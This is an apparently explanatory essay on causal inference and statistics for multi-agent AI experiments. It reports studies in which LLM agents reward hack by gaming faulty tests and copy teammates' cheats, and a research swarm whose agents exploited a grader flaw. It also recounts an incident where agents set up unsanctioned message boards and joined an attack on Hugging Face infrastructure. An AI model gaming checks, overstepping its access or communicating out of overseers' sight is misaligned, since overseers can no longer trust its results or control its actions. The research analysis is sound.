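It was clear who had influenced whom in the conformity experiments because the tester wrote the peers' answers, but this is usually unclear in a live group. If ten agents on a team all cheat, one may have started and the rest copied it, or all ten may have reacted independently to the same broken test. Isolating the agents from one another would stop the copying, but not the cheating caused by the broken test.

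### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski set out the difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may act alike because they respond to one another, because similar people ended up in the same group, or because they all face the same conditions.

Suppose 100 two-agent coding teams produce these results: both agents cheat in 34 teams, one cheats in 32, and neither cheats in 34. An agent with a cheating partner cheats 68% of the time, and an agent with an honest partner 32% of the time. Three quite different stories produce exactly these numbers:

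- **Copying.** All agents and tasks are alike. One agent goes first and cheats half the time. The second cheats 68% of the time after seeing a cheat and 32% after seeing honest work.
- **Sorting.** Nobody sees a partner's work. Half the teams pair two agents whose persona makes them cheat 80% of the time, and the other half pair two agents who cheat 20% of the time.
- **Shared conditions.** Nobody sees a partner's work, and all agents are alike. Half the teams have a broken test, which leads each agent to cheat 80% of the time. With a sound test the rate is 20%.

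In the last two stories, both agents cheat in 0.5 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 34% of teams, just as they do with copying.

More data of the same kind would not help. Let an agent's cheating rate be *y* = *a* + *bȳ* + *cz*, where *ȳ* is the average rate in its team and *z* is the share of the team's tasks that are impossible. Averaging over the team gives

*ȳ* = (*a* + *cz*)/(1 − *b*).

If cheating rises by 0.4 points for every point of *z*, the data fit *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.4, which means no copying. They fit *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2 equally well, in which case copying would double the effect of the tasks. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone which causes the other.

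### Planting the behaviour, and shuffling the neighbours

A tester can break the tie by intervening. One way is to assign partners at random. Another is to plant the behaviour, by having a scripted agent cheat in some randomly chosen teams and work honestly in the others. In the example, these steps change the gap between agents with cheating partners and agents with honest ones:

| | Copying | Sorting | Shared conditions |
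|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed teams** | 36 points | 36 | 36 |
| **Partners assigned at random** | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| **First agent's behaviour planted at random** | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning partners at random keeps similar agents from sorting together, but partners still share a task, so a broken test can make them behave alike even if neither copies the other. Only planting a behavior in the partner isolates copying. Planting also fixes exactly what the partner does, whereas a randomly assigned partner that cheats may also write longer explanations or sound more confident, and the agent might be responding to that.

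Sometimes the question is how large a treatment's spillover is. Hudgens and Halloran answered it for vaccines in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008) by randomising in two stages. The researcher first assigns each group a high or a low share of treated members, and then draws the treated members at random within each group. Suppose the treatment is an instruction to report faulty tests, which goes to two agents in ten in some teams and eight in ten in others. With invented cheating rates:

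| | Instructed agents | Other agents | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 in 10 instructed** | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| **8 in 10 instructed** | 10% | 25% | 13% |

The direct effect compares agents with and without the instruction within one kind of team. It is −40 points where few agents have the instruction and −15 where most do. The spillover compares agents without the instruction across the two kinds of team, and is 25 − 60 = −35 points. Moving an agent from the top right cell to the bottom left one changes its rate by −50 points, which is the spillover of −35 plus the direct effect of −15. A tester who ran only teams where most agents have the instruction would report an effect of 15 points, even though raising the share of instructed agents cuts cheating by 39 points overall. The method assumes no spillover between teams.

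Agents on a network may not form separate teams. For this case, Aronow and Samii's *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2017) has the researcher define a few levels of exposure, such as "at least one neighbour is a planted cheater". The researcher then uses the known assignment procedure to calculate each agent's probability of each level, and weights each agent's result by the inverse of its probability of the level it received.

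The weights are needed even when cheaters are planted at random. If each agent has a 10% chance of being a planted cheater, an agent with six neighbours has a 47% chance of exposure and one with two neighbours has a 19% chance. Suppose exposure has no effect, and half the agents have six neighbours and cheat 40% of the time, while the other half have two neighbours and cheat 10% of the time. Exposed agents will then cheat 31% of the time and unexposed agents 22%. With the weights, both figures are 25%. The estimate still depends on how exposure is defined, and it will be misleading if agents also respond to neighbours of neighbours.

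### The sentence behind the first cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used planted behaviour on a large scale to study reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Its 17 preregistered experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

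Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass it.

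In Experiment 1, 7% of lone agents cheated. In Experiment 2, teams of 4 and 16 shared a record of their members' submissions, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round. This difference doesn't by itself show that working in a team encourages cheating, because the record was still empty in that round and the agents had nobody to copy.

Experiment 3 traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Together, the three experiments fill in a two-by-two table:

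| Empty record | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Lone agents** | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| **Team agents** | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The sentence adds 37 points for lone agents and 27 for team agents. Being in a team doesn't increase cheating and may reduce it slightly, though the cells come from experiments with somewhat different problems, so small differences between them mean little. Vaid describes the first-round cheating as spontaneous, but the table suggests a shared cause in the environment, because every team agent had read the same sentence.

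### Seeing a teammate cheat

Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from Experiment 2, where live teammates filled the record. If so, the experimenters did not assign which agents saw a cheat, and all agents may have been more inclined to cheat on some problems than on others. If agents cheated independently at a rate of 33%, only about one in 550 teams of 16 would contain no cheater. The honest records therefore probably came from the small teams, or from problems on which hardly anyone cheated.

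Experiment 16 avoids this by planting between zero and three accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-5.6-luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **gpt-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One planted cheat raises gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate by 52 points, far less than the 90-point gap between 94% and 4%. Nearly all of the discrepancy is in the baseline, which is 44% here rather than 4%. Differences between problems are a likelier explanation than honest records restraining agents in Experiment 2. Experiment 13 suggests that honest records have the opposite effect, since only 2 of 314 agents on its problem cheated with an empty record, while 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. The 52-point effect is still very large, and copying is its only plausible cause.

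Vaid expected approval to drive the copying, and tested this by showing the same cheat with different signs of acceptance. These results for gpt-5.6-luna come from Experiments 3, 5 and 6:

| What the record and instructions contained | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Cheat, no label, no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
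| Cheat without a label, acceptance sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, acceptance sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Seeing the cheat alone raises the rate from 6% to 64%, and the signs of approval add another 32 points. The acceptance sentence alone raises it from 6% to 44%, and seeing an accepted cheat adds another 52 points. The sentence and the cheat partly substitute for each other, so each one's share of the increase depends on which is counted first.

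Disapproval reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In Experiment 12, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

An agent that copies a cheat may be following a peer or picking up a technique, and several results favour the second explanation. Among lone agents in Experiment 1, an anonymous snippet of a working cheat raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In Experiment 4, all 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat had no effect (53 of 84, against 54 without it), while a warning from an honest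 agent cut the number to 18. The warning identified the faulty test and repeated the rule, so it may have worked as much by reminding agents of the rule as by applying social pressure.

Cheating also carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for the first problem, 70% cheated on the next, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the first group had probably cheated on the first problem, so they may have been continuing their own behaviour. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

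### Neighbours in a network

For Experiment 14, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous submissions of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents worked honestly, and no submission had an acceptance label. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

This comparison is not randomised. Vaid chose the planted cheater, but every later cheating neighbour was a live agent that cheated for its own reasons. The two groups also differ in time, because agents in later rounds had more cheating neighbours and had seen more honest attempts fail. The networks used two problems, and all 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the difference between problems. The agents also come from only 12 networks, so there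 are far fewer independent observations than agents.

On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, but at most six of the 191 live agents in a network, or about 3%, had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Even if all six copied it, most of the agents that cheated had no planted cheater beside them to imitate. Vaid noticed this too and ran Experiment 13 to look for a cause, which revealed the effect of failing teammates.

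Cheating then rose to 30% over the next three rounds. Copying probably contributed, given the effect of planted cheats in the smaller experiments. Measuring how much it contributed would require matching networks in which the planted agent works honestly. Vaid did assign warnings by network. In the networks where honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

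### Which models copy

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied accepted cheats, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. (With no cheats in 84 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.)

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the reverse. They trained small open models until those models cheated habitually, and then gave other models their passing submissions to different problems as reference code. One source hid its cheat in a file that looked like ordinary test set-up. The other used a bare command with no obvious connection to the problem. These are the results with ten reference submissions:

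| Model | Copied the set-up cheat | Copied the command cheat | Used a cheat after failing, set-up source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 24.9% |

The last column covers only agents that failed on their first submission and then revised it using test feedback. It isn't comparable with the first two columns because it excludes agents that cheated successfully on the first attempt. But it does show that a low rate on first attempts is weak evidence of how an agent behaves after a failure.

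The two studies are compatible because they tested different versions of Claude in different environments. Copying on the first attempt fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, so an even lower rate for Opus 5.5 would fit that trend. But the tasks also differed. In Vaid's experiments, no honest solution could pass, and the instructions explicitly prohibited cheating. Hu and colleagues used problems that had honest solutions, and their references came from other problems.

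The outcome measures differ in a way that can hide copying by strong models. Hu and colleagues count a confirmed cheat only if the submission passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter check of its answers. An agent that copies the cheat into a correct program passes both, so its copying doesn't count. GPT-5.5's near-zero rate may partly reflect its programming skill. Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can also mean a model failed to understand the cheat. To compare models fairly, a tester would have to give them all the same impossible task, rule and planted cheat.

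Their best evidence for transmission comes from a controlled comparison in which a planner agent advised another agent that wrote the code. With an ordinary Qwen planner, the coders cheated on at most 1% of problems. With a version of the same model that had learned to cheat, all 13 coder models cheated at least occasionally, and Llama-3.3-70B did so on up to 40.9% of problems. The coders and problems stayed the same, so the cause must lie in the planner's training and the plans it led to.

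### When copying spreads

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for a cheat to spread after its source has left. Each agent sees *k* passing submissions from the previous agent. Let *x* be the share of cheats among them, θ the chance that an agent adopts a cheat when exactly one of its *k* references contains one, and *u* its success rate when none does. While *x* is small, an agent sees a cheat with probability of about *kx*, so it produces a new cheat with probability *kx*θ. Dividing by *u*, the approximate rate at which it produces passing submissions, gives the share of cheats at the next step:

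*x*(next) ≈ *Rx*, where *R* = *k*θ/*u*.

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, *R* is 0.625 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly, and a 1% share of cheats falls to 0.06% after six steps. If they solve only 40%, *R* is 1.25, and the same 1% share grows to 3.8%. The agents' tendency to copy is the same in both cases, but on hard problems there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

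Imitation and a shared cause can both contribute to the same cheating. Difficult tasks can give agents a reason to cheat and also help a cheat spread once one agent has found it. Hu and colleagues saw chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents amplify cheating on hard problems, and the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain.

### Changes of mind without peers

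The same question arises in debates between agents. Agents that exchange answers and end up agreeing may have persuaded one another, or some might have changed their answers anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change their answers anyway. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

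Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when alone, 46.8% after seeing the others' answers and 50.6% after also seeing the reasoning. A study without the first condition could have attributed all the changes in the second to peers. The paired results for the first two conditions are:

| | Changed after seeing peers' answers | Kept the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed when alone** | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
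| **Kept the answer when alone** | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| **Total** | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

Agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing peers' answers. In 55.1% of these cases, the agent had also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same one. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for cases where an agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. There were 960 such cases, or 29.3% of the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same when agents were alone.

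Even this figure probably includes some chance changes, because an agent that reconsiders alone once might answer differently if it did so again. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o's answers to three identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of paired comparisons. If peers had no effect, the two cells with 581 and 1,094 cases would be about equal, because only chance would separate the two attempts. The difference of 513 is 9.9% of all answers. Peers may have swayed more agents than that, since peers who agree with an agent can keep it from changing its answer, which adds to the 581. Asking each agent to reconsider alone twice would show how many supposedly stable answers change without peers.

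The wording of the request is another shared cause. On the second set of questions, agents given a fixed first answer changed 8.8% of answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The rate varies even more between models. On the main questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, so a correction measured on one model won't work for another.

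Controlling the peers' answers gives firmer evidence that they influence an agent's own. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues chose what the four peers would answer. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

### The DeepMind research swarm

Some striking cases of apparent imitation had no such controls. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the grader. Within half an hour, the swarm had "solved" the other 34.

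All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. Of these agents, 9% exploited the flaw and dismissed the rule against cheating, and another 5% did so after first refusing. Another 24% protested or reported it, and 62% never noticed. The agents' different mathematical personas might explain some of the differences, and so might what each agent happened to read.

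Agents could easily copy each other's cheating because the system placed every accepted proof in a shared library. But each problem also went permanently to whoever submitted first, so every fraudulent proof left fewer problems for everyone else. The agents who changed their minds cited both what their peers had done and the shrinking supply of problems. One concluded from its peers' unpunished cheating that the threat of rejection was "a bluff", while another saw the problems running out and decided to cheat faster. By then, the remaining problems were those nobody had yet solved honestly.

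Of the 38 agents who noticed the cheating, 14 joined in, but this isn't a rate of imitation, because the 14 include the agent that found the flaw, and agents looking for shortcuts may have been more likely to notice. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. This makes an accident unlikely but doesn't separate imitation from a shared cause, because each run presumably combined the same library with the same rule about whether problems lock after the first submission. A factorial design could separate them by testing all four combinations of a library that shows or hides accepted proofs and problems that lock or stay open.

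### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had more participants and even less control. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour that a shared environment triggers in many agents at once, and the evidence for each is different.

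The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. This is strong evidence that the tasks influenced use of the board, but it doesn't show how. Agents with unsolved tasks may have looked harder for alternatives, or they may have kept working for longer and had more time to find the board. OpenAI reports that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed.

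The model's role is harder to assess. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. To tell from those shares which model was more prone to join, we would need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started, on which tasks and with what budgets. The published accounts leave out some of this information. In separate evidence about training, OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

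After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same test under different instructions and software. Switching from the basic research set-up to the one for ChatGPT could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. This comes closest to an experiment and suggests that the model's tendency depended heavily on its environment. But the instructions and software changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

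Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but as Anderson's point about selection implies, those agents were not a random sample. The timing is better evidence that messages spread the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent shared a working method. The agents' tasks were just as impossible the day before, so a constant feature of the test cannot explain why so many joined at that moment.

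The message may have provided an opportunity more than an example to follow. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period, allowing several motives each:

| Stated motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
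| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The two most common motives come from the test, which all the agents shared. They are weaker evidence of what triggered the decision, because an agent can want a solution for days and act only when a peer shows it how. Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications in detail, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples of messages that did and did not have an effect. One agent stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

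Agents invented the board more than once. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier board on 6 July. Two days later, agents began communicating through a new one, and about five hours after that, another agent, unaware of that board, set up what became the main one. A shared cause can explain this second invention, but imitation within the test can't. The cause could be impossible tasks combined with a habit from training, where OpenAI later found rare cases of agents improvising similar channels. Once the main board existed, the spread of particular methods and assignments clearly depended on messages.

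Researchers could separate these causes in a closed replica of the test. They would give every agent the same budget, assign solvable and impossible tasks at random, and show some agents messages from the original board and others unrelated messages. Running the experiment on both models would add the third factor, the model itself. For now, researchers could run only the half that uses the other model, because OpenAI has withdrawn the internal model even from its own researchers.

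## What counts as one independent observation

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. These roughly 480 agents provide less evidence about how such agents behave than 480 independent agents would, because they had read the same posts, and without one of those posts most of them might never have joined. Once agents can influence each other, one agent's behaviour helps predict what the rest will do, so each further agent adds less evidence than the one before.

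Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when someone counts such agents as separate observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packets in one run. The packets share one random seed and one set of conditions, so they are a million measurements of a single observation. The guide recommends finding the level at which the experiment starts afresh, reducing each unit at that level to one number, and analyzing those numbers.

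When agents interact, one independent observation is usually one run, but it depends on what carries over from one interaction to the next. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) counts each game as one observation when its agents don't remember earlier games, and each run of several games as one observation when they do.

### The design effect

How much a group of agents is worth depends on how alike its members are. Let *r* be the correlation between two agents from the same run, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between runs. If each agent's outcome has variance *s*², the average of *n* agents has variance

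(*s*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

If the agents were independent, the variance of the mean would be *s*²/*n*. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative.

The 12 networks of 256 agents that Vaid built contain 3,072 agents. With an assumed *r* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the agents carry about as much information as 223 independent ones. Other values of *r* give:

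| Correlation within a network | Design effect | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,072 |
| 0.01 | 3.55 | 865 |
| 0.05 | 13.75 | 223 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 256 | 12 |

If 30% of agents cheat overall, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the underlying cheating rate typically differs from one network to another by about 10 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate is then 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 if the agents were independent.

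Making the networks bigger would hardly help, because no network can count as more than 1/*r* independent agents, or 20 in this case. The same 3,072 agents in 384 teams of eight would count as about 2,276 independent agents if *r* stayed at 0.05. But *r* might change, because the session effects that economists find in human experiments can depend on group size.

The correlation can also be negative. If two agents divide a fixed prize, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so *r* is −1 and the design effect is zero. Their average share is half the prize in every run, whatever they do.

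This formula applies when the tester assigns each condition to a whole run. If half the agents in each run get one persona and half get another, anything that shifts all the agents in a run together cancels out of the comparison. The variance is then multiplied by 1 − *r* instead, so correlation makes the estimate slightly more precise. The drawback is that the two halves can affect each other, which is called spillover.

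### Thirty rounds of talk, on and off

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether copies of a model remain separate observations after they talk to each other. Each run had eight Qwen3-122B agents with identical instructions and settings. Each agent also received one of two private briefs about how to divide a budget. In the main condition, the agents then split into two groups of four and held paired conversations within their group for 30 rounds. In the control condition, they had the same briefs but never talked.

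Zheng and colleagues used two scenarios, a community grant called Greenfield and a company's spending on automation called Riverton. Every agent answered a ten-question personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after each run. The researchers measured each agent's drift by adding up the absolute changes in its five trait scores, on a scale from 0 to 20, and then averaged the drift over the eight agents in the run.

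| Condition | Runs per scenario | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and talk | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Brief and solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Talk only | 5 | 2.413 | 1.363 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.188 | 0.979 |

With the briefs held fixed, talk raised the drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton. Zheng and colleagues take the close match as a sign that the effect is stable across scenarios. But without briefs, talk added 1.225 in one scenario and only 0.383 in the other, so the match may be partly due to chance.

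In the solo-writing condition, the most informative part of the design, each agent made as many calls to the model as a talking agent but used them to reason about the budget without a partner or messages. This raised the drift over the brief-only level by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three quarters of the effect of talk. The remaining 0.230 in Greenfield and 0.200 in Riverton could be social, but neither figure is statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). Their 95% intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so the social part could be anything from nothing to more than half of the total. Zheng and colleagues call the comparison between talk and no talk "pure interaction", although it includes the effect of producing 30 rounds of text.

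### Exact permutation tests

The method used to calculate the p-values doesn't assume any particular distribution of drift. If talk made no difference, each run would have had the same average drift whether its label was "talk" or "no talk". There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 runs get the "no talk" label. The researcher calculates the difference in means for each, and the p-value is the share of labellings whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

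In Greenfield, every run with talk drifted more than every run without it. No other labelling of the runs gives as large a difference in either direction, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, five labellings, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the real one in either direction, so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

With few runs, the number of possible labellings limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. Six runs can be assigned to two conditions, three to each, in only 20 ways. Even if all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10.

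| Runs per condition | Labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues hit this floor when they removed the software that extracts structured memories from conversations. They compared three runs with briefs and talk against three with neither. In Greenfield, the runs with both drifted by 2.0 to 3.2 and the runs with neither by 0.7 to 0.9. A test that treated the 24 agents in each condition as separate observations gave p = 0.00000006, while the exact test on the same data gave 0.10. Six runs are too few for the exact test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect, so the 0.10 doesn't mean that the effect is absent.

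If two models play in the same game, the natural test swaps their labels within each game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used this test on a game where agents contribute to avert a shared loss. For each game in a set of ten, it measured the gap between Qwen3-235B's payoff and that of the other players. If the model made no difference, each gap would be as likely to be positive as negative. Ten games have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns, so the one-sided p-value can go as low as about 0.001.

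### Whether a change in the average shows dependence

Agents are dependent only if those in the same run end up more alike than agents from different runs of the same condition. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents lose their independence when they talk, but their main result is a change in the average. In Greenfield, extraversion scores rose in all eight runs with talk, which is evidence of talk's average effect but not of dependence. Eight agents who each read a long novel alone might also all change their answers to a questionnaire and still be independent of one another.

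The correlations within runs measure this directly, and Zheng and colleagues report them:

| | Brief and talk | Brief only |
|---|---|---|
| **Greenfield** | −0.079 | 0.129 |
| **Riverton** | 0.034 | 0.043 |

In both scenarios, the correlation was lower when the agents talked than when they didn't. The largest design effect in the paper, 1.91, comes from a condition in which the agents had no contact. With so few runs, chance alone typically shifts the correlation estimates by 0.07 to 0.09, so they are very imprecise. They are consistent with no correlation, but also with a correlation of 0.1, which would make eight agents worth fewer than five independent ones.

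What the agents wrote about the budget provides better evidence of dependence. Zheng and colleagues measured how much more wording agents shared with their own group than with the other group. Among agents who talked without briefs, this excess overlap grew from 0.027 after five rounds to 0.109 after 30 in Greenfield, and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. It did not grow among the solo writers. Talking therefore made members of a group discuss the topic more alike, though Zheng and colleagues note that some of this similarity is shared vocabulary.

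Their advice to count each run once is still sound. They switched communication between agents on or off for a whole run at a time, the agents had ample opportunity to influence each other, and a handful of runs is too few to show that the correlation within a run is small enough to ignore.

A permutation test can show that the labels matter, but not why. Zheng and colleagues also compared talk with no talk on five other models, with three runs per condition. The average effect was positive for all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if each direction were a coin toss. But the DeepSeek runs with talk used a version the provider called deepseek-chat, and those without talk used deepseek-v4-flash, so the change of version could explain DeepSeek's average effect of +0.125. Without DeepSeek, four positive results out of four would happen by chance one time in 16.

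A later set of tests compared eight runs with five for each model. The effect was clear in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini drifted only 0.112 more with conversation than without it in Greenfield, and 0.003 more in Riverton. Conversation seems to shift some models' answers much more than others'.

### Errors clustered by run and by pair

Reducing each run to one number discards details that a researcher may need, such as which persona each agent had. The researcher can instead keep the agent-level data and correct the standard error with a method called clustering.

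If 0, 1, 2, 6, 8 and 7 agents cheat in six runs of ten agents, the overall rate is 40%. If the 60 agents were independent, the standard error would be 6.3 percentage points. Clustering by run means adding up the agents' deviations from the overall rate within each run (−4, −3, −2, +2, +4 and +3 agents) before squaring them, which accounts for agents in the same run deviating together. With the usual correction for a small number of clusters, the standard error is 13.9 points. Calculating it from the six run averages alone gives the same figure.

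*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ordinary clustered standard errors can be too small when there are fewer than about 20 clusters, and recommends checking them against bias-corrected versions. Vaid's 12 networks fall below that number. Researchers who simulate societies can reach it if they are willing to pay for enough runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which criticises earlier work for relying on single runs, ran its simulated technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed.

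The researcher also has to choose what to cluster by. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) clusters its main results by the exact mix of agents in each trading team, and notes that treating markets as independent gives smaller standard errors. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analyse 2,040 games of the cooperative card game Hanabi between people and AI partners. Two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays. Clustering by game would treat those two people's games as unrelated, so Fukushima and colleagues report intervals clustered by participant.

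Round robins are harder because every result depends on two agents. If one agent is unusually gullible, that can affect all 23 of its pairings in a 24-agent tournament. Clustering by pair handles repeated meetings between the same two agents, but it treats those 23 pairings as unrelated. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives a standard error that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share an agent.

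In one of their simulations, each pair's error is the sum of one random quantity for each member and one for the pair, all with variance 1. Twenty members form 190 pairs, and each pair shares a member with 36 others. The variance of the average over all pairs is (3 + 36)/190, compared with 3/190 if the pairs were independent. The average is therefore only as precise as one from about 15 independent pairs, which is fewer than the number of members.

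Aronow and colleagues found their method reliable with about 50 to 100 members. The negotiation competition exceeds that with 451 agents, but most tournaments between models fall far short of it. A tester with ten models can avoid the problem by making claims only about those ten. The models' peculiarities are then part of what the tester is measuring, and new matches between them are independent observations.

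### Personas, opponents and scenarios are samples too

The same choice arises for everything else the tester picks. An experiment with five personas may have thousands of independent runs and still contain only five observations of how personas differ. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Researchers would test a few nouns and a few verbs on many people, find a reliable difference, and conclude that nouns and verbs differ in general, though other words might have given a different result. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researchers analyzed their chosen words as if they were the only ones of interest.

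Suppose model B cooperates more than model A by these amounts with five personas:

| Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Persona 4 | Persona 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +28 | −4 | +16 | +8 | +10 |

With 1,000 runs for each model and persona, the average difference has a standard error of about one point, so the true difference for these five personas is almost certainly between 8 and 12 points. An estimate for personas in general rests on only five observations, one difference per persona. Their standard deviation is 12.5 points, so the standard error is 12.5/√5 = 5.6, and the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +26. A million more runs on the same five personas would leave that interval almost unchanged. Twenty personas with the same average and spread would narrow it to between 4 and 16.

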